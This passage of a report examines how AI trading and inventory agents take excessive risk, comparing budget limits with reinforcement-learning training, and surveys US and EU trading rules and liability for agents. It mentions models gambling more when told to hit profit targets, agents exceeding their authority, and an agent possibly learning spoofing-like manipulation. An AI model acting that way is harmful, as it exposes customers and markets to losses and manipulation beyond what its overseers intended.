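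To test for loss chasing, Du gave the models negative feedback and measured how often their next answers became riskier. The rate was 0.089 for the largest modified model, 0.243 for the ordinary LLaMA 2 of the same size and 0.187 for GPT-4. Du also adapted the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn to avoid decks of cards that offer large wins but larger losses. The models chose between ways of answering instead of decks, and the share of good choices rose from 58.9% to 78.4%.

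The paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in loss chasing, 24.3% in the abstract and 52.4% in the results section. The 52.4% figure compares the modified model with GPT-4. Compared with the ordinary LLaMA 2, which is the fairer baseline, the reduction is 63%. No comparison in the results gives 24.3%, but the ordinary model's rate is 0.243, so that number may have been copied into the abstract by mistake. The abstract also reports an 18.7% fall in overconfidence, but the results section gives that figure for a combined gambling score and reports a 33.3% fall in overconfidence.

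The results tables give no margins of error or number of runs. Du added the components one at a time, but reported only the combined gambling score and the accuracy of probability judgements for each step, so we can't tell how much of the fall in loss chasing came from training and how much from the filter. The proposal is worth testing on repeated bets, but so far it offers almost no evidence about agents that handle money.

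### Training agents to manage stock

Better evidence comes from agents that order stock. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s, and compared training against a spending limit.

A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case they owe but can't deliver. Shipments take two weeks to arrive, only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players can't communicate. Customers buy four cases a week at first and then eight. Players often react to a shortage by ordering too much, partly because they overlook beer already on its way, and the orders grow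 larger further up the chain.

Long and colleagues ran each setting 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions, and the results varied widely. In 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in its worst game.

The spending limit gave each agent a fixed budget and did not allow orders beyond the money left. These are the average costs in 20-week games:

| Model | No budget limit | Budget limit | Saving |
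|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | 41% |
| Qwen | $728 | $708 | 3% |

The Qwen model had the lowest starting costs, so it had the least to gain. It's unclear which model this was, because it appears as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results. In the 25-week games, a budget limit saved Qwen-3 4B 22%. This saving may be larger because the longer game gave ordering errors more time to build up, or because the models were different.

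Next, the researchers tried repeated sampling, in which the model answered each ordering question 10 or 100 times and the most common answer became the order. This should help if the bad orders are random errors, but the orders still varied widely between games and some were extreme. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a sound ordering policy, so asking it again mostly repeated the same errors.

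They then trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning. At each step, the model played a group of simulated games with randomly generated demand, and the software compared the costs. For each decision it calculated

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

where the reward is the cost with a minus sign. Training made decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The most successful version scored each order by the costs that the same player faced from that week to the end of the game. All four players used one shared model, so it learned from every position in the chain.

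The table compares the results in 25-week games. Variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between games | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40%, almost twice as much as the budget limit did. The limit reduced the relative variation between games about as much as training did, without changing the model. Using both gave the best results, but Long and colleagues call the extra gain over training alone incremental and advise that companies don't need both.

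The trained model also proposed smaller orders, none above 100 cases in any of the 30 games, even though it had no budget limit. This is direct evidence that training can make an agent less inclined to overspend, whereas a limit may only block the excess spending.

Training failed when each player learned alone. Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on its own costs. The models still placed extreme orders, and the average cost was higher than with the untrained model. The researchers conclude that effective training needs cost information from the whole chain. But when they trained their best shared model, they also scored each decision by one player's own costs, so the important difference may be that it learned from all four positions. Either way, companies would have to pool data they might prefer to keep private.

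### From ordering beer to placing bets

Ordering inventory resembles trading in that the agent spends money repeatedly, learns the result later, and can make things worse by overreacting to a setback. Repeated sampling will probably fail in trading too, because a consistently overconfident model will tend to give the same bad answer many times.

The budget limit should carry over too, since it works whatever the agent's reason for overspending, though the size of the saving may differ. In the 25-week games, Long and colleagues set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A company can only estimate its future demand, and a trader has no comparable figure for how much it ought to spend.

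The benefits of training are the least likely to carry over. The Beer Game score rewarded low costs and had no penalty for risk. The model learned to avoid very large orders because they raise costs on average. On the 60% coin, a larger stake raises the average profit, so the same kind of training would push an agent toward staking everything. The training also relied on games that have simple rules and take little computing to simulate, whereas a simulated market may leave out the events that ruin a trader.

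A trading agent would therefore need to be trained on a score that explicitly accounts for risk. No one seems to have trained a language model on such a score and then tested whether its caution lasts when it bets repeatedly from a shrinking balance.

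## What do financial rules require of firms and customers who use agents?

The law requires firms, but not their customers, to set some external limits on agents. Regulators wrote most of these rules before language models could trade, with faulty trading software in mind. The law doesn't require anyone to train an agent to be cautious.

### The American market access rule

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, requires brokers to check orders before they reach a stock exchange. Brokers have had to comply with this rule, Rule 15c3-5 or the "market access rule", since July 2011.

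The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a hypothetical program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks.

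Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that:

- would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit that the broker set in advance
- falls outside the broker's limits on price or size, or looks like a duplicate
- involves a security that the customer may not trade

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The credit, price and size limits must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can change them.

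The SEC wrote the rule to protect brokers, other traders and the financial system. It let each broker decide the size of the limits and didn't require a loss budget. Suppose a customer puts $5,000 in an agent's account and can't borrow. The broker has no money at risk, so it may let the agent spend the full $5,000 on one company's stock. If the stock falls 60%, the customer loses $3,000 even though every check worked.

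A legal duty to have controls doesn't guarantee that they work. Knight Capital's disaster came in 2012, the year after the rule took effect.

### Europe's rules for trading by algorithm

The European Union has more detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that algorithmic trading covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines the details of an order. A language model that decides how many shares to buy seems to fit that definition.

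| Safeguard | American market access rule | European RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake cap | Limits on the price and size of each order | Limits on the price, value and volume of each order |
| Exposure cap | A credit or capital limit for each customer | Limits on market and credit risk, and on each strategy's positions |
| Loss budget | None required | None required by name |
| Halt | No separate kill switch required | The firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately |
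| Restart | No specific requirement | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate trade reports | Alerts within five seconds, watched by the trader and by independent risk staff |

RTS 6 also addresses several weaknesses found in agents' spending controls. A firm must count each order toward its limits as soon as it sends the order, which prevents several waiting orders from together exceeding a limit. It must compare its trading records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if they supply real-time data. A firm can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, for that specific trade, after its risk staff have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

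The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says a firm should be able to withdraw all its orders at once with a single decision. RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

Some of the requirements are hard to apply to language models. Before using an algorithm, a firm must have a testing method that ensures the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This standard is demanding for language models because they can make different decisions on identical inputs. Firms must also record every material change to their trading software and who approved it. RTS 6 doesn't mention prompts, but small edits to a prompt can change how an agent behaves, so a careful firm would treat a new prompt or any model update as a material change.

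In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing with a section on AI in algorithmic trading. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI explicitly, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that a firm using someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

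### Does a customer's own agent fall under these rules?

Neither rule directly binds a retail customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. In the United States, the market access rule instead binds the broker, which must check every order it sends to an exchange, whether a person or a program wrote it. The SEC explicitly includes individuals among the customers whose orders brokers must control.

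Robinhood says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit its customers' agents. This doesn't conflict with the market access rule, because a broker can check an order without knowing anything about the model that produced it. But it means no one at the broker has to check whether the agent is reckless.

In Europe, the requirements depend on how the order reaches the exchange. Some firms offer "direct electronic access", which lets a client send orders to an exchange under the firm's own trading code. Under RTS 6, the firm must apply its own checks and monitoring to these orders, and only the firm may set the limits. Before granting access, it must also examine the client's strategies, controls and ability to pay.

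An ordinary retail app may not provide this kind of access, and a broker that only routes a customer's order is not trading by algorithm under the EU definition. A customer's own agent might therefore fall outside RTS 6, although the broker would still have its other legal duties.

The American rule covers only securities, such as shares and share options. An agent that trades commodity futures falls under different laws, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces.

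### What FINRA asks firms to consider

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises American brokers, discusses AI agents in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or lack specialist knowledge, and that their reasoning may be hard to trace.

FINRA also warns that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. One example would be a trading score that ignores debts beyond the account's balance. The warning applies most directly to agents that engineers train on a score. Instructions to reach a profit target also made some models gamble more, although a customer who gives a ready-made model such instructions hasn't designed a reward function. FINRA doesn't explain how a firm should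 test for either problem.

It suggests that firms consider:

- how to monitor which systems and data an agent can use
- where a person should review its work
- how to track its actions and decisions
- how to restrict what it can do

For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used.

None of these suggestions is a new rule. FINRA writes that firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new issues, and it sets no maximum order, loss or number of trades. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post on FINRA's website, repeats the list of risks and includes trade execution among six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore. It states that it creates no new legal requirements.

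The suggestions could still matter in a dispute, because FINRA's existing Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. A firm that let an agent trade without tracking its actions might struggle to show that it met that standard.

### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, all the agent's investment decisions count as the customer's own, and the customer assumes all risk for its trades. The customer is also responsible for monitoring the agent, though the page warns that the agent's strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

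InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that if a customer complains, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did. This could show that the agent did not follow the instructions, but Robinhood's terms still disclaim responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions.

These terms don't settle every legal question. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at the American firm Husch Blackwell, points out that an agent recommending or making trades might be giving investment advice. It is unclear whether the agent's developer, the platform or the company that licenses the software to customers would then be the legal adviser. The lawyers expect that courts could take years to decide such cases.

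For payments, the main question is whether the customer authorised the transaction. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers out of a bank account. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. If courts treat an agent like such a person, a customer who gave it access would generally bear the cost of its mistakes. The Act doesn't mention AI agents, so this is uncertain.

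The question is also open in Britain. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that consent, disputes and liability for mistaken payments are among the biggest issues. The British finance ministry plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

Who bears a loss affects who has a reason to prevent it. Suppose an agent manages a $2,000 account. It might lose the full $2,000 on shares, or it might sell the uncovered option described earlier and lose $9,900. If the broker's terms hold up in court and nobody sues the developer, the losses fall as follows:

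| What the agent does | Customer | Broker | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the $2,000 on shares | Loses $2,000 | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |
| Loses $9,900 on the uncovered option | Loses $2,000 and owes $7,900 | Loses up to $7,900 if the customer can't pay | Loses nothing |

The broker therefore has a strong financial reason to limit debts but a much weaker one to offer a loss budget. It may even benefit from frequent trading if it earns money on each order. The developer's main reasons for caution are its reputation and the risk that a court will hold it liable after all. The customer has the most to lose but can use only the controls that the broker and the agent's software provide.

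Even so, most of the brokers' systems in the options-trading audit allowed trades that could lose an unlimited amount. Brokers may be relying on the collateral they demand for such trades, but it can fall short when prices jump.

An investment firm has better incentives when it trades with its own money, because it bears the loss and controls the limits. It may still take too much risk if its collapse would hurt others, which is one reason regulators don't leave the limits entirely to firms.

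### What legislators and regulators did in 2026

In June, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, with 13 questions about agents that trade for retail customers. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. They also asked what liability developers bear, when an agent or its developer must register with the SEC, and whether Congress needs to pass new laws.

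The limits they listed don't include a loss budget, although a funding limit does the same job if the account can't borrow and the owner doesn't refill it. They asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), had found no public reply by 13 August.

In May, SEC chairman Atkins spoke in favour of flexibility toward new technology and cited the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s as an example of a thoughtful response to innovation (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). This suggests that the SEC under Atkins is more likely to offer exemptions or guidance than to impose strict new limits on agents.

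The CFTC's staff issued an advisory in December 2024 reminding firms that existing law applies to their use of AI. LexBlog notes that the advisory didn't explain how to apply laws that depend on a person's intentions. One example is the ban on spoofing, or placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. An agent might learn that placing and cancelling orders moves prices in its favour, without anyone planning it. The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but it's unclear whether the same reasoning covers an agent that devises the tactic itself.

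RTS 6 partly avoids the difficulty of proving what an agent intended. It requires firms to run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation in all trading through their systems, including trading by clients. If a firm fails to look for those signs, a regulator can punish it without proving intent.

The Bank of England has been more concerned about many agents selling at once. In April, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on whether agents follow one another and deepen a sell-off. The Bank is developing simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which agent design features cause this.

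By late June, the bank's position seemed to be changing. Breeden said in a speech that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches and building public-policy goals into agents' objectives. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the bank insisting that existing rules were enough. The speech was not a formal proposal, and Breeden noted that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

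### Are new rules needed?

The case for keeping the existing rules is that they apply to what a firm does, whatever technology it uses. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the American law firm Debevoise, argues that the present framework "squarely applies" to agents, since both the SEC and FINRA have said that a firm's obligations don't change when it uses generative AI. A limit on order size works the same way whether an oversized order comes from a language model, an older trading program or a person's typing mistake. Rules written for today's models could also become outdated quickly, whereas the market access rule covers agents' orders without having been rewritten.

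Detailed requirements for agents could push smaller brokers out of the business, because larger firms can absorb the cost of complying more easily. The SEC estimated in 2010 that 1,375 brokers would spend about $114 million, or roughly $83,000 each, to set up the controls it required.

This case is strongest for dangerous orders and weakest for customers' losses. The rules can stop a runaway program from flooding an exchange, but they don't stop an agent from slowly losing a customer's whole deposit. The law also generally lets people lose their deposits through their own bad trades, but a customer who uses an agent might not understand its strategy or be awake when it trades.

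One modest change would require brokers to offer customers a loss budget and to calculate the worst possible loss on an options order before accepting it. Brokers already hold the account data needed for both, and the rule wouldn't need to define AI. Customers could still choose a high budget, so the rule would give them a way to limit their losses without deciding how much risk they may take.

There is also a good argument for market-wide rules, because a firm can't see what other firms' agents are about to do. In the simulated crashes, halting agents without selling their shares worked well when every agent had the same controls. An owner who halts alone gives up the chance to sell early while other agents keep pushing the price down. A regulator or an exchange could require everyone to halt, but it would have to choose a threshold that doesn't constantly interrupt normal trading.

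A general requirement for human approval is harder to justify. FINRA presents human approval as something to consider, and Breeden doubts that it is realistic for every action. Requiring approval only for unusually large orders, or for raising a limit, would demand much less of customers.

These rules mostly control the orders an agent places rather than its tendency to take risks. The main exceptions are RTS 6's testing requirements and FINRA's warning about reward functions, but neither specifies a test for loss chasing or excessive bets.
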